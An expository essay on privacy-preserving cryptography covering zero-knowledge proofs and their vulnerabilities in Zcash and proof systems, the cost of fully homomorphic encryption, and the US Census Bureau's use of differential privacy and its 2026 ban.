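Privacy is optional in Zcash, and most of its coins are outside the private pools. On Ethereum, a larger blockchain that also runs programs, the proofs have a use that does not depend on secrecy. Since 2020, services called rollups have processed batches of payments on their own computers and sent Ethereum a short proof that the results are correct. Checking a Groth16 proof costs about as much as ten simple payments, whether the batch holds 100 payments or 10,000, although the rollup also pays to publish some data about each one. Many rollups hide nothing, so they need soundness and short proofs but not zero knowledge. In 2025 the two largest rollups still used another method, which accepts results unless somebody challenges them within about a week.

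*Shipping an L1 zkEVM #1* (Gold, 2025) set out a plan to use such proofs throughout Ethereum. The computers that maintain the network now rerun every payment and program. Instead, one of them could prove that a block of transactions is correct, and the rest could check the proof. According to *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025), the time to prove a block fell from 16 minutes to 16 seconds and the cost fell by a factor of 45. By December 2025, the best systems could prove 99% of blocks in under 10 seconds on the intended hardware.

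Age checks brought zero-knowledge proofs to people with no interest in cryptocurrency. A digital driving licence contains the holder's data and the issuer's signature. Showing the signature to a website would identify the holder as reliably as a name would. The phone can instead prove that it holds a validly signed licence with a birth date more than 18 years ago.

Google announced this feature for its Wallet app in April 2025 and published the code that July. The designers, Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat, reported that a phone can make the proof in about 1.2 seconds. Their method needs no trusted setup and works with the elliptic-curve signatures that issuers already use, so governments don't have to change how they sign licences. The European Commission's age-checking app, released as a blueprint in July 2025, started with single-use certificates and left zero-knowledge proofs for later.

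### Did cryptocurrency money set the timing?

Cryptocurrency supplied a suitable problem for zero-knowledge proofs as well as money. The money cannot explain Pinocchio, which was designed to let customers check work they had sent to cloud computers. Few cloud customers wanted this, because making a proof takes thousands of times more computation than the work itself, and a customer who already has a contract with a large company can simply trust it. On a blockchain, thousands of computers would otherwise repeat the work because they have no reason to trust each other, so one proof can save a great deal of repetition despite the computation needed to make it.

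Money was probably the most important factor after 2013. Zcash launched three years after Pinocchio, and companies then competed to make proofs faster. The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the blockchain, also pays for theory. Its grants for early 2026 include one for formalizing definitions and theorems about Reed–Solomon codes in the Lean proof checker (Ethereum Foundation, 2026).

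Age checks suggest that zero-knowledge proofs would eventually have found users even without cryptocurrency. The demand came from laws that require websites to check ages, and Google's design draws on academic work on interactive proofs. But far fewer engineers would have known how to build such systems, and fewer people would have looked for flaws in them. I would guess that general-purpose proofs would have appeared at about the same time, and widely used products several years later.

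### Counterfeit coins in Zcash

Zero knowledge makes a soundness failure especially dangerous, because nobody can see a forged coin in a system that hides amounts. Zcash has had two flaws of this kind.

The first came from a 2014 paper that modified Pinocchio and relied on the resemblance between the two schemes instead of giving a full security proof of its own. The modified setup published extra numbers that honest users never needed. OSV's *CVE-2019-7167* (2019) describes how a cheat could use them to turn the proof of one statement into an apparently valid proof of another.

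Ariel Gabizon, who worked for the company behind Zcash, noticed the mistake on 1 March 2018, the night before a conference talk. Hackett (2019), in *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency*, reports that only four people knew at first. They hid the repair in a planned upgrade that replaced the flawed proof system that October, and told the public in February 2019. They saw no sign that anyone had forged coins but could not rule it out.

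The second flaw was in the list of rules that a payment must satisfy, not in the proof system. For example, suppose the rules require the coins going out to add up to the coins coming in, but the programmer forgets to forbid negative amounts. Someone can then turn 10 coins into 12 and −2, keep the 12, and produce a valid proof that they followed every rule.

Zcash's missing rule was a subtler flaw, present since May 2022. According to TradeInformer's *Zcash patches critical Orchard flaw that could have enabled unlimited counterfeit ZEC*, the researcher Taylor Hornby found it on 29 May 2026 with help from an Anthropic model. Developers repaired it within five days. The currency's price fell by more than half after the news, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026).

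In June zkSecurity (2026), a company that audits such systems, proved in Lean that the repaired rules were sound. Its staff had translated the rules from Zcash's code by hand with AI help, so they could not be certain that the two versions matched. In July Zcash opened a new, formally verified pool and restricted the old one to withdrawals. It also began limiting how many coins can leave the old pool. This limit needs no cryptography, and it stops counterfeit coins there from raising the total supply above its cap.

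### When the hash function is not an oracle

Since the early 2000s, theorists had known of protocols that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real hash function. Most engineers ignored these protocols because theorists had designed them to fail. But in January 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov broke a proof system that the company Polyhedra was selling.

Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) explains the attack. The system proves that a program gives a certain output, and derives its challenges partly from a hash of the program. A program can easily contain a real hash function, although it could not contain a random oracle. The attackers wrote a program that computes which of its own steps the verifier will check and makes those steps look right. They could hide it inside another program without changing that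 program's normal results, then "prove" a false output.

Polyhedra soon installed a fix that the researchers had suggested, which requires the program to be simpler than the hash function so that the program can't contain it. Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, extended the attack to variants of two other proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, in which software converts a program into equations. Fenzi also proved that deriving the first challenge from the equations instead of the program prevents this attack.

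Experts disagree about how dangerous the attack is. Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, considers the broken cases too contrived to threaten real systems. Ran Canetti of Boston University told Quanta Magazine that it is "probably a pretty serious attack", since someone could slip the malicious code into a complicated program. Justin Thaler, of Georgetown University and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, was more worried in the short term about ordinary programming mistakes.

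Thaler had good reason to worry about those. In *Unfaithful claims*, Sheoran and Wik describe the same mistake in six proof systems, including one from Andreessen Horowitz and the same Polyhedra system that the January 2025 attack had broken. Each system computed a challenge from a hash that left out some of the claims the challenge was supposed to test. In Schnorr's protocol, the equivalent mistake is to leave Alice's public key out of the hash. A cheat can then fix the first message, compute the challenge, choose any answer, and solve for a public key that fits. Sheoran and Wik used the flaws to "prove" impossible statements, such as a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Developers fixed all six systems between October 2025 and March 2026.

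Sheoran and Wik blame research papers, which usually describe the interactive protocol and leave programmers to decide what to hash. The random-oracle theorem does not cover a system that hashes too little, so these failures are not evidence against the theorem.

### Conjectures about Reed–Solomon codes

STARKs and similar systems check whether the prover's data is close to a valid Reed–Solomon codeword. The number of spot checks needed depends on how likely each one is to catch a cheating prover. Suppose the code makes the data four times longer. Mathematicians had proved roughly that each check misses a cheating prover at most half the time, so 128 checks reduce the prover's chance of success to 2⁻¹²⁸. Many designers assumed a stronger conjecture, under which each check misses only a quarter of the time and 64 checks give the same security.

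*On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, November 2025) showed that the strongest form of the conjecture is false. Two other teams published similar results within days. Kadianakis estimates that a system advertised as having 100 bits of security, meaning that a forger needs about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, might have only 80.

Designers can fall back on settings supported by proved theorems or adopt a slightly weaker conjecture. zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* calculates that the proved settings roughly double the proof size and checking time, while the weaker conjecture adds at most 2–3%. Neither option makes proofs noticeably slower to produce.

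The Ethereum Foundation decided to rely on proved security rather than conjectures in its own plans. It asked teams to reach 100 bits of proved security by the end of May 2026, with proofs of at most 600 KiB, and 128 bits by the end of the year, with proofs of at most 300 KiB. It also set up a prize for settling the parts of the conjectures that remain open. The foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (August 2026) acknowledged that deployed systems still needed the conjectures to reach their full 128 bits, and invited people to use AI agents on a test case.

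In July, Jo (2026) proved a result beyond the earlier limit in *Reed–Solomon Mutual Correlated Agreement Beyond the Johnson Radius*. Jeronimo (2026) followed in September with a more general method in *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*. Both results are for sufficiently large codes, so engineers still have to find out whether the codes they use are large enough, as they did with polar codes and Kyber.

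| Milestone | Simple proofs of identity | Short proofs for any computation |
|---|---|---|
| Problem stated | 1985 | 1985 for zero knowledge; about 1990 for short proofs |
| Theorem proved | 1986, under a hardness assumption | 1986 for every NP statement; 1992 for short proofs; both under hardness assumptions |
| Efficient construction | 1986, Fiat and Shamir; 1989, Schnorr | 2013, Pinocchio; 2016, Groth16 |
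| Standard published | 1999, ISO | No general standard from NIST or the IETF |
| First product | About 1990, satellite-television cards | 2016, Zcash |
| Majority use | No firm date | Not reached by 2026 |

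## Why is fully homomorphic encryption still expensive?

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read. The customer encrypts the data, the server works out an encrypted answer, and only the customer can decrypt it. Ron Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos suggested in 1978 that this might be possible, and Craig Gentry described the first plausible scheme in 2009. In September 2026, a small fraud detector still took about 4,000 times as long on encrypted data as on plain data. Zero-knowledge proofs have a similar overhead, but many computers can rely on one proof, while a homomorphic computation usually serves a single customer.

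### Half an answer in 1978

RSA in its basic form already allows multiplication of encrypted numbers. With Bob's modulus of 33 and exponent of 3, the number 4 encrypts to 31 and the number 2 encrypts to 8. Multiplying 31 by 8 and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 17, which is the encryption of 8. Anyone can therefore multiply two encrypted numbers without knowing either of them, but RSA offers no way to add them. Later schemes allowed addition but not multiplication, and one from 2005 allowed any number of additions but only one multiplication.

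A general method needs both addition and multiplication. Multiplying two bits gives 1 only if both are 1. Adding them gives 1 if exactly one is 1, provided we keep only whether the total is odd or even. Programmers can build any computation from these two operations and the constant 1.

Gentry's definition in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* also excludes a trivial solution, in which the server returns the encrypted data with a description of the calculation, and the customer decrypts the data and does the calculation. The definition requires that decrypting the answer take no longer than decrypting a freshly encrypted message, however long the computation was.

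### Arithmetic on encrypted bits

The easiest scheme to follow comes from van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues (2010), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers*. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, the customer picks a random q and a small random r, and computes

c = pq + 2r + m.

Cryptographers call 2r + m the noise. To decrypt, the customer measures how far c is from the nearest multiple of p. An odd distance means the bit was 1, and an even distance means it was 0. With p = 101, two encryptions of 1 might look like this:

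| Bit | q | r | Noise | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 712 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 3 | 1,215 |

The server sees only the last column. If it adds the two ciphertexts, it gets 1,927, which is 8 more than a multiple of 101. Since 8 is even, the sum decrypts to 0, as it should for 1 + 1. If it multiplies them, it gets 865,080, which is 15 more than a multiple of 101, so the product correctly decrypts to 1.

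If the server multiplies that product by 712 again, the noise grows to 15 × 5 = 75, which is more than half of 101. The nearest multiple of 101 is now 26 above the ciphertext instead of 75 below it. Since 26 is even, the customer decrypts the result as 0 when the correct answer is 1.

The scheme needs noise. If the ciphertexts were exact multiples of the key, such as 707 and 1,212, Euclid's algorithm for finding the greatest common divisor would immediately reveal the key, 101. With noise, security depends on the assumption that nobody can feasibly find the key p from numbers that are only close to its multiples.

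A longer key postpones the failure but makes ciphertexts much larger. Gentry gives example sizes as formulas in a security parameter. At the common setting of 128, the fresh noise has 128 bits and the key has 16,384, so fewer than 128 fresh ciphertexts can be multiplied together. The random number q has about 34 billion bits, so encrypting one bit takes over 4 gigabytes. Such formulas overestimate the sizes needed in practice. A similar one for RSA gives keys of two million bits, while real keys at this security level have 3,072. Even so, the integer scheme was never a serious candidate for products.

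### Bootstrapping

Decryption removes noise, but the server does not have the key. Gentry solved this by giving the server an encrypted copy of the key and having it run the decryption as one more computation on encrypted data.

1. The customer creates two keys and encrypts the first one under the second.
2. The server computes under the first key until a ciphertext is almost too noisy.
3. The server encrypts that ciphertext again, bit by bit, under the second key.
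4. Using the encrypted copy of the first key, the server runs the decryption procedure on these bits. This strips off the inner layer of encryption, along with its noise.
5. The server now has the same message under the second key, with only the noise that step 4 added.

Gentry compares this to a jeweller whose workers assemble rings inside locked gloveboxes. The gloves stiffen after a minute, so a worker puts the first box inside a second one that already contains the first box's key, unlocks the first box there, and continues with the second box's fresh gloves.

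The method works only if decryption is simple enough for step 4 to leave room for at least one more operation. The integer scheme narrowly fails this requirement because dividing by p involves multiplying long numbers. Gentry fixes this by publishing a long list of numbers in which a small, secret selection adds up to 1/p. The server can then do most of the division beforehand, which reduces decryption to a short sum. This requires a second hardness assumption, that nobody can find the selection. To avoid a new key for every stage, designers also encrypt a key under itself. Gentry knew of no attack on this shortcut but said that it is typically hard to prove safe.

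Bootstrapping makes fully homomorphic encryption possible, but also slow. Gentry's original construction runs a complete decryption with every addition or multiplication, and each bit handled in that decryption is a large ciphertext.

### From half an hour to a tenth of a second

In 2010, Nigel Smart and Frederik Vercauteren tried to implement a version of Gentry's lattice scheme. They implemented the part before bootstrapping, but estimated that bootstrapping itself would need a lattice with 134 million dimensions. They could not generate keys for more than 2,048 dimensions.

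Gentry and Halevi implemented the whole method in 2011 in *Implementing Gentry's Fully-Homomorphic Encryption Scheme*. One bootstrap took 30 seconds with 2,048 dimensions and 30 minutes with 32,768, and the public keys ranged from 70 megabytes to 2.3 gigabytes. Their rough analysis suggested that the scheme might be secure at 8,192 dimensions or more, so the 30-second version was probably too weak to use.

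Three families of schemes then replaced the original, all based on learning with errors, the problem behind Kyber. Brakerski, Gentry and Vaikuntanathan introduced the first, BGV, in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption without Bootstrapping*. BGV slows the growth of noise. Suppose the noise starts at 10³ and decryption fails when it approaches 10³⁰. Multiplying two equally noisy ciphertexts roughly squares the noise, so it grows to 10⁶, 10¹² and 10²⁴, and a fourth round would push it past the limit. In BGV, the server scales the ciphertext down by 10³ after each round, which reduces both the noise and the limit. The ratio between them stays the same, but the next multiplication squares a smaller number. The noise returns to 10³ after each round while the limit falls to 10²⁷, then 10²⁴, and so on, so the server can complete eight rounds instead of three and can finish a short computation without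 bootstrapping.

CKKS, published in 2017, works with approximate decimal numbers and treats noise like ordinary rounding error. This suits machine learning, where a small error in each number rarely matters. But in 2021 Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed that an attacker who sees decrypted CKKS results can use the errors in them to recover the key, so designers now add extra noise to any result the customer will share.

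Schemes in the third family, which includes TFHE, bootstrap often but make each bootstrap fast. Ducas and Micciancio reduced the time per bootstrap to about half a second on a personal computer, compared with about six minutes for HElib, the leading software of 2014. Chillotti, Gama and colleagues (2017), in *Faster fully homomorphic encryption*, reduced it to less than 0.1 seconds. These times overstate the advantage over HElib, which refreshes many values at once. If a batch holds 1,000 bits, six minutes is 0.36 seconds per bit.

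### The overhead in 2026

Bootstrapping has become faster, but customers care about performance on whole tasks. Kun (2026), in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*, gives unusually frank figures for Google's HEIR, which converts ordinary programs into ones that run on encrypted data.

| Task | Encrypted | Unencrypted | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card-fraud detector, one processor thread | 2 s | 0.5 ms | 4,000 times |
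| Recommendation model, one processor thread | 5 min | 10 ms | 30,000 times |
| Recommendation model, encrypted version on a GPU | about 0.5 s | 10 ms, on a processor | 50 times |

The last comparison favors the encrypted version, because only that version uses a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Kun acknowledges this and calls the speed on some small problems "reasonable if you squint". The fraud detector is also an easy case, because it is small enough to avoid bootstrapping and the customer's data fits in one ciphertext. A ten-layer network that detects a spoken keyword took 20 minutes, and the larger examples needed 60 to 90 gigabytes of memory.

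Much of the overhead comes from the size of the ciphertexts. Under widely used security tables from 2018, a ciphertext can consist of two lists of 16,384 numbers, each 438 bits long, or about 1.8 megabytes. In CKKS, a ciphertext of this size can hold up to 8,192 values. The encrypted data is about 55 times as large as the original if the customer fills the ciphertext with 4-byte numbers, and about 5,500 times as large if the customer encrypts only the fraud detector's 82 inputs.

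Moving all this data between memory and processor can take longer than the arithmetic. Bootstrapping makes this worse because the server must constantly use a large encrypted key. *YATA* (Matsuoka and Sato, 2026) identifies memory bandwidth as the main bottleneck in TFHE, so its chip compresses the bootstrapping key.

Some overhead would remain even with small ciphertexts and instant bootstrapping, because the server cannot use the data to decide what work to skip. An ordinary program can find a name in a sorted list of a million by checking about 20 entries. A server working on encrypted data must process every entry, since skipping one would reveal that it was irrelevant. It must also compute both branches of every "if". Guan's *SoK* (2026), a survey of more than 125 works, treats this as a different form of computing that requires different programming methods. Customers can reduce the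 work by giving up some privacy. Gentry points out that revealing which 1% of their files matter can cut the server's work by a factor of 100.

### Special chips

DARPA, the US military's research agency, started the DPRIVE programme to build chips for encrypted computing, and in 2021 it chose Intel to lead one of four teams. Intel's *Encrypted Computing* describes the resulting accelerator, Heracles, which the company demonstrated in early 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it* reports that Heracles performs the underlying mathematical operations 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core Intel server processor.

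Those figures do not show that chips can eliminate the fraud detector's 4,000-fold overhead, because Intel measured individual operations. A complete task also involves moving data and work on the customer's side. In Kun's test, encrypting the inputs alone took 19 milliseconds, about 37 times as long as running the whole model unencrypted. The customer does that encryption, so a faster chip in the server cannot shorten it.

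ITdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* calls the chip a proof of concept because few people run fully homomorphic encryption workloads today. This reasoning may be partly circular, since customers have stayed away because of the delays the chip is meant to remove. The Stack's *Is fully homomorphic encryption cryptography's holy grail inching closer to mainstream use* also attributes slow adoption to latency.

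### Small tasks in real products

Microsoft's Edge browser has used homomorphic encryption since 2021 to check whether a user's passwords appear in leaked databases. Since 2024, iPhones have used it to identify unknown callers and to recognise landmarks in photos, without revealing the number or the picture to Apple.

Most of these tasks are lookups, which need very little multiplication. Suppose a server holds the records 6, 9 and 4, and a user wants the second one. The user's phone sends encryptions of 0, 1 and 0. The server multiplies each record by the matching ciphertext and adds up the results, which gives an encryption of 0 × 6 + 1 × 9 + 0 × 4 = 9. The server does the same work for every record, so that work doesn't reveal to it which one the user wanted. One round of multiplication adds little noise, so the server never has to bootstrap.

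Apple also makes the kind of trade Gentry described in its landmark search. The phone tells the server which part of the database to search. To limit what this reveals about the user, the phone also sends fake queries through an anonymising relay.

Fully homomorphic encryption can also hide data on blockchains, whose records everyone can read. The French company Zama launched a system for confidential payments on Ethereum at the end of 2025. It keeps balances encrypted, and a payment requires only a comparison, a subtraction and an addition. Owners still need to see their balances, so Zama divides the decryption key among several operators, who use secure multiparty computation to decrypt balances without reassembling the key. Privacy therefore depends both on the encryption and on enough operators refusing to collude.

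Standards for fully homomorphic encryption are incomplete. A consortium that includes Microsoft, IBM and Intel published security tables in 2018, which designers use to work out how large a ciphertext must be. The tables do not specify data formats, so products from different companies cannot necessarily exchange encrypted data. ISO's 2019 standard covers only schemes that can add encrypted numbers but not multiply them, and ISO has since worked on a series of standards for the BGV, CKKS and TFHE families. The consortium's shared benchmarks make products easier to compare. Niobium (2026), which sells an encrypted cloud service, has adapted a benchmark for finding the database records most similar to an encrypted query.

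### Will better hardware be enough?

The main rival to fully homomorphic encryption is also hardware: the secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that decrypts data and works on it out of reach of the server's owner. It can run ordinary programs, usually with an overhead well below a factor of two. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel is replacing its older enclaves with TDX, which protects whole virtual machines.

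Enclaves give a weaker guarantee, because the user has to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody tampers with the machine. In October 2025 researchers extracted keys from current Intel and AMD enclaves by placing equipment that cost less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory. Both companies exclude such physical attacks from their security model. Homomorphic encryption would have withstood them, because the server never holds the key. But an enclave can show which program it is running, while homomorphic encryption alone does not stop a server from computing the wrong thing.

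Apple's choices suggest where homomorphic encryption stops being practical. Apple uses it for lookups, but when an iPhone needs a large AI model, Apple decrypts the request on servers with secure hardware. The fraud detector has about 19,000 weights, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, whereas even a small language model has around a billion. Even if chips cut the overhead to a factor of ten, serving such a model would still take ten times as much computing power, and few companies would pay for that when secure hardware costs so much less. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) calls cryptography combined with secure hardware "our most powerful tool" for protecting digital lives. Goldwasser co-founded Duality, which sells homomorphic encryption, so she has little reason to play down what it can do alone.

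New attacks could also force another increase in the computation required. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the advantage of Anthropic's still impractical quantum attack grows with the size of each structured block in a lattice. That size is always 256 in Kyber, but homomorphic schemes usually have a single block with a size in the many thousands, so an improved attack might affect them more. BGV can also use unstructured lattices, for which CIRG reports no better attack, but this requires much larger keys and makes arithmetic slower.

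Better chips will probably make homomorphic encryption practical for larger databases and modest AI models. For large models, enclaves are likely to keep their advantage unless customers stop trusting them after a serious breach, or somebody finds a homomorphic scheme that needs far less data per operation.

| Milestone | Fully homomorphic encryption |
|---|---|
| Problem stated | 1978 |
| Theorem proved | 2009, under hardness assumptions |
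| Efficient construction | 2011–12 for short computations, BGV; none yet for large ones |
| Standard published | 2018 for security parameters, from an industry consortium; 2019 from ISO, for schemes that only add |
| First product | By 2021, Microsoft Edge's password check |
| Majority use | Not reached by 2026 |

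## How did differential privacy reach the US census, and why was it banned there?

Differential privacy adds random numbers to statistics before publication, which takes very little computing power but makes the statistics less accurate. Four researchers defined it in 2006, the US Census Bureau was using it by 2008, and it protected the results of the 2020 census. In June 2026 the Bureau's parent department banned it, although nobody had found a fault in the mathematics.

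### Too many accurate answers

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim studied a database that holds one secret bit for each of n people, such as whether they have a certain disease. Users can ask how many people in any group have the disease, and they get an answer with a small error. Dinur and Nissim proved that if the errors are well below √n, an attacker who asks enough questions can work out almost everyone's bit.

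Suppose there are 10,000 people and every answer is within 5 of the truth. The attacker asks about thousands of random groups, each containing about half the people, and looks for a list of 10,000 bits that fits all the answers. A list that is wrong about 1,000 people would typically miscount a random group by about 16, so roughly half the groups would rule it out. Any list that fits all the answers must therefore be nearly right.

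This attack works equally well whether the errors come from rounding or from random noise of the same size. An agency that wants to keep individual records secret has to publish fewer statistics or less accurate ones.

### The 2006 definition

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that people could not learn without it. No useful database can meet that standard. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer who knows that Alice smokes learns something about her health, even if she was not in the study.

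Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith instead limited what anyone can learn from Alice's own record. Take any two databases, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S].

Suppose 40 people in a village have the disease. Changing one person's record changes this count by at most 1, and the 2006 paper proved that adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε is enough. With ε = 0.5 the scale is 2, and the probability density of noise x is ¼e^(−|x|/2). If the agency publishes 43, the noise was 3 if the true count is 40, and 4 if it is 39. Noise of 3 is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely as noise of 4. No other output separates the two cases better, so an attacker who started out 50% sure that Alice was ill can end up at most 62%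 sure. The published count is within 6 of the truth 95% of the time.

Privacy losses add up. If the agency publishes a second statistic about the same people with ε = 0.5 and fresh noise, the two ratios multiply to at most e^0.5 × e^0.5 = e^1, so the total ε is 1. If it published the same count 100 times, each time with fresh noise, anyone could average the results and get within about 0.3 of the truth. The total ε would be 50, which guarantees almost no privacy. Agencies therefore fix a total ε, called the privacy-loss budget, and divide it among the statistics they publish. If ten counts share a total of 0.5 equally, each gets 0.05, and the 95% margin of error on each count grows from 6 to 60.

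### Commuting maps, browsers and phones

The first deployment came in 2008, only two years after differential privacy was defined. OnTheMap, a Census Bureau website that shows where the people who work in an area live, began using artificial home locations drawn from a noisy model of the real ones. One of its designers was John Abowd, an economist who worked at both Cornell and the Bureau, so the theorists did not have to find an organization willing to use their idea. The team had to relax the definition slightly, allowing the privacy bound to fail with a probability of one in 100,000.

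Google's RAPPOR (2014) collected statistics from Chrome, for example to detect malicious software that changes people's home pages. The browser added the noise before sending anything, so Google never held the true answers. RAPPOR builds on a survey technique from 1965. To answer a yes-or-no question, you toss a coin. If it lands heads, you tell the truth. If it lands tails, you toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. People whose true answer is yes then report yes three-quarters of the time, and people whose true answer is no report yes one-quarter of the time, so ε is ln 3, or 1.1. If 40% of reports are yes, the true share is 30%, since 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.40.

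With a million users, this method typically miscounts by about 1,000 people. An agency that holds the true answers and adds Laplace noise at the same ε would miscount by about one person. Adding noise on the user's device therefore works better for companies with millions of users than for a census, which has to describe small villages.

Apple announced its own system in 2016 but did not say what ε it used. Jun Tang, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues examined the software on a Mac in 2017 and found an ε of 1 or 2 for each item sent. But the software could send many items, and the privacy allowance renewed every day, so the total ε could reach 16 a day, or 480 in a month. Apple objected to adding up privacy losses across different kinds of data. Outsiders could measure the parameters only because the software ran on their own machines.

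| Deployment | Year | ε |
|---|---|---|
| OnTheMap | 2008 | 8.6 |
| Google's RAPPOR | 2014 | About 2 per item and up to 8 or 9 over a user's lifetime, as *Wired* reported in 2017 |
| Apple | 2016 | 1 or 2 per item, up to 16 a day |
| US census, redistricting data | 2021 | 19.61 |

### Reconstructing the 2010 census

US law forbids the Census Bureau from publishing anything that identifies a person's answers. From 1990 to 2010 the Bureau relied mainly on swapping, which exchanges the records of some households with those of similar households elsewhere. The Bureau kept the rate secret, so users could not tell how much swapping had changed the data.

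Before the 2020 census, the Bureau tested whether swapping had worked. Its staff took a few dozen of the tables published for 2010, treated them as a set of simultaneous equations, and solved for 309 million individual records, each with a block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. Of these, 46% matched the real records exactly, and 71% matched when allowing ages to differ by a year. The staff then linked the reconstructed records to commercial databases that contain names, and correctly identified 52 million people, or 17% of the population.

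The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that the experiment had no control group. They simulated random guessing and found that it would produce most of the matches on age and sex, because a typical block has many people of common ages. Abowd, by then the Bureau's chief scientist, and his colleagues responded by testing the reconstruction on 3.4 million people who didn't belong to the largest racial group in their block, so guessing that group would always be wrong. The reconstruction gave their race and ethnicity correctly 95% of the time. This reply is convincing for those people, who also have the most to lose from exposure. The figure of 52 million probably overstates how much an attacker would learn.

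### How the 2020 system worked

The Bureau built a system that added noise to counts for the nation, states, counties, neighbourhoods and blocks, instead of publishing much less data. The number of homes in each block stayed exact, as did state populations, which determine how many seats each state has in Congress. The software then adjusted the noisy counts, working from the nation down to blocks, so that they were whole numbers, none was negative, and the counties in each state added up to the state's total.

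The noise alone would have averaged out to zero, but this adjustment creates a bias. If a block has no Asian residents and the noise is −3, the software has to publish 0, but if the noise is +3, it can publish 3. Across many blocks, the small counts come out too high, and because the totals are fixed, larger counts elsewhere come out too low.

In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, Desfontaines argues that the Bureau chose differential privacy because, of the methods that stopped the reconstruction attack, it kept the statistics most useful. He says the Bureau also set the parameters to make the data as useful as possible at an acceptable level of protection, rather than to obtain a strong provable guarantee.

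### What does an ε of 19.61 promise?

The Bureau's early test data had a total ε between 4.5 and 6. After complaints about accuracy, it tried 12.2. In June 2021 it chose 19.61 for the redistricting data, made up of 17.14 for tables about people and 2.47 for tables about housing.

At this setting, the theorem alone rules out very little. An attacker's odds could in principle grow by a factor of e^19.61, or about 330 million. Someone who thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that a neighbour had given a certain answer could end up 99.7% sure of it.

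Defenders of the system have good reasons to think the real protection is stronger than the total suggests. The total is calculated for an attacker who already knows everyone else's answers and combines every table at every level. Only about 4% of the budget for people went to counts for individual blocks, where a person is easiest to pick out. The 2020 system also used Gaussian noise, so the privacy loss varies from draw to draw. For the tables about people, the loss against this attacker would typically be about 2.6, which multiplies the odds by 13. It exceeds 17.14 only about once in ten billion draws.

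A factor of 13 is still much weaker protection than the factor of 1.65 in the village example. Confidence in the 2020 system therefore comes partly from the theorem and partly from the Bureau's tests of what attackers could do, much as confidence in Kyber comes from failed attempts to break it.

In March 2025 NIST published SP 800-226, its guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees. NIST did not name a safe value of ε. It advised buyers to check first what the value covers, since an ε of 2 per person is a much stronger guarantee than an ε of 2 per person per day. The guidelines also cover how the system collects and stores the true data, who can see it, and software faults such as rounding errors in the noise generator. The Department of Commerce, which includes NIST, banned the method in its statistical agencies 15 months later.

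### Demographers and Alabama object

Many demographers thought the Bureau was solving a problem the law did not require it to solve. Ruggles and colleagues argued in 2019 that the law forbids publishing data that identifies someone, and that a reconstructed record with no name identifies nobody. They also worried that research on small places would suffer. Some published results were impossible, such as blocks with children but no adults.

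Desfontaines thinks part of the anger arose because the errors became visible. The Bureau had deliberately added errors to census figures since 1990 by swapping records, but it said so little about this that users could ignore it. His explanation is fair, but the new method also added errors to figures that swapping had left alone. In 2010, for example, swapping did not change the number of people in any block.

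Alabama relied on this difference when it sued in March 2021. It argued that the Bureau owed the states accurate population counts for drawing voting districts and was about to give them deliberately wrong ones. Researchers at Harvard reported that the April test data made it hard to draw districts with equal populations and tended to undercount racially mixed areas. The Bureau answered that swapping strong enough to stop the attack would do more damage, and raised ε from 12.2 to 19.61. A team led by the mathematician Moon Duchin found that most of the noise cancels when mapmakers combine many blocks into a district.

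In June 2021 a three-judge court refused to block the release, partly because the data did not exist yet and nobody could show harm from it. Alabama dropped the case that September. States across the country used the data to draw their maps, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*. In 2025 America First Legal, a group co-founded by President Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, brought a new challenge. The judges in that case ruled it was too late to sue, and the refiled case targets a different statistical technique.

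### The order of 4 June 2026

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (Department Administrative Order 216-26, 2026) forbids noise infusion in every statistical product of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It defines noise infusion as modifying a dataset by adding random values. The agencies must prefer coarsening, which means rounding figures, grouping them or giving ranges, and may withhold figures only as a last resort.

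The ban goes well beyond differential privacy. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) also counts swapping and synthetic data as noise. However, *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that officials said at a statisticians' conference in August that they could still use probabilistic rounding. Such rounding might, for example, turn 41 into 40 four times out of five and into 45 otherwise, but always leave 40 unchanged. It is random but not differentially private, because a published 45 proves that the count was not 40, which no finite ε allows.

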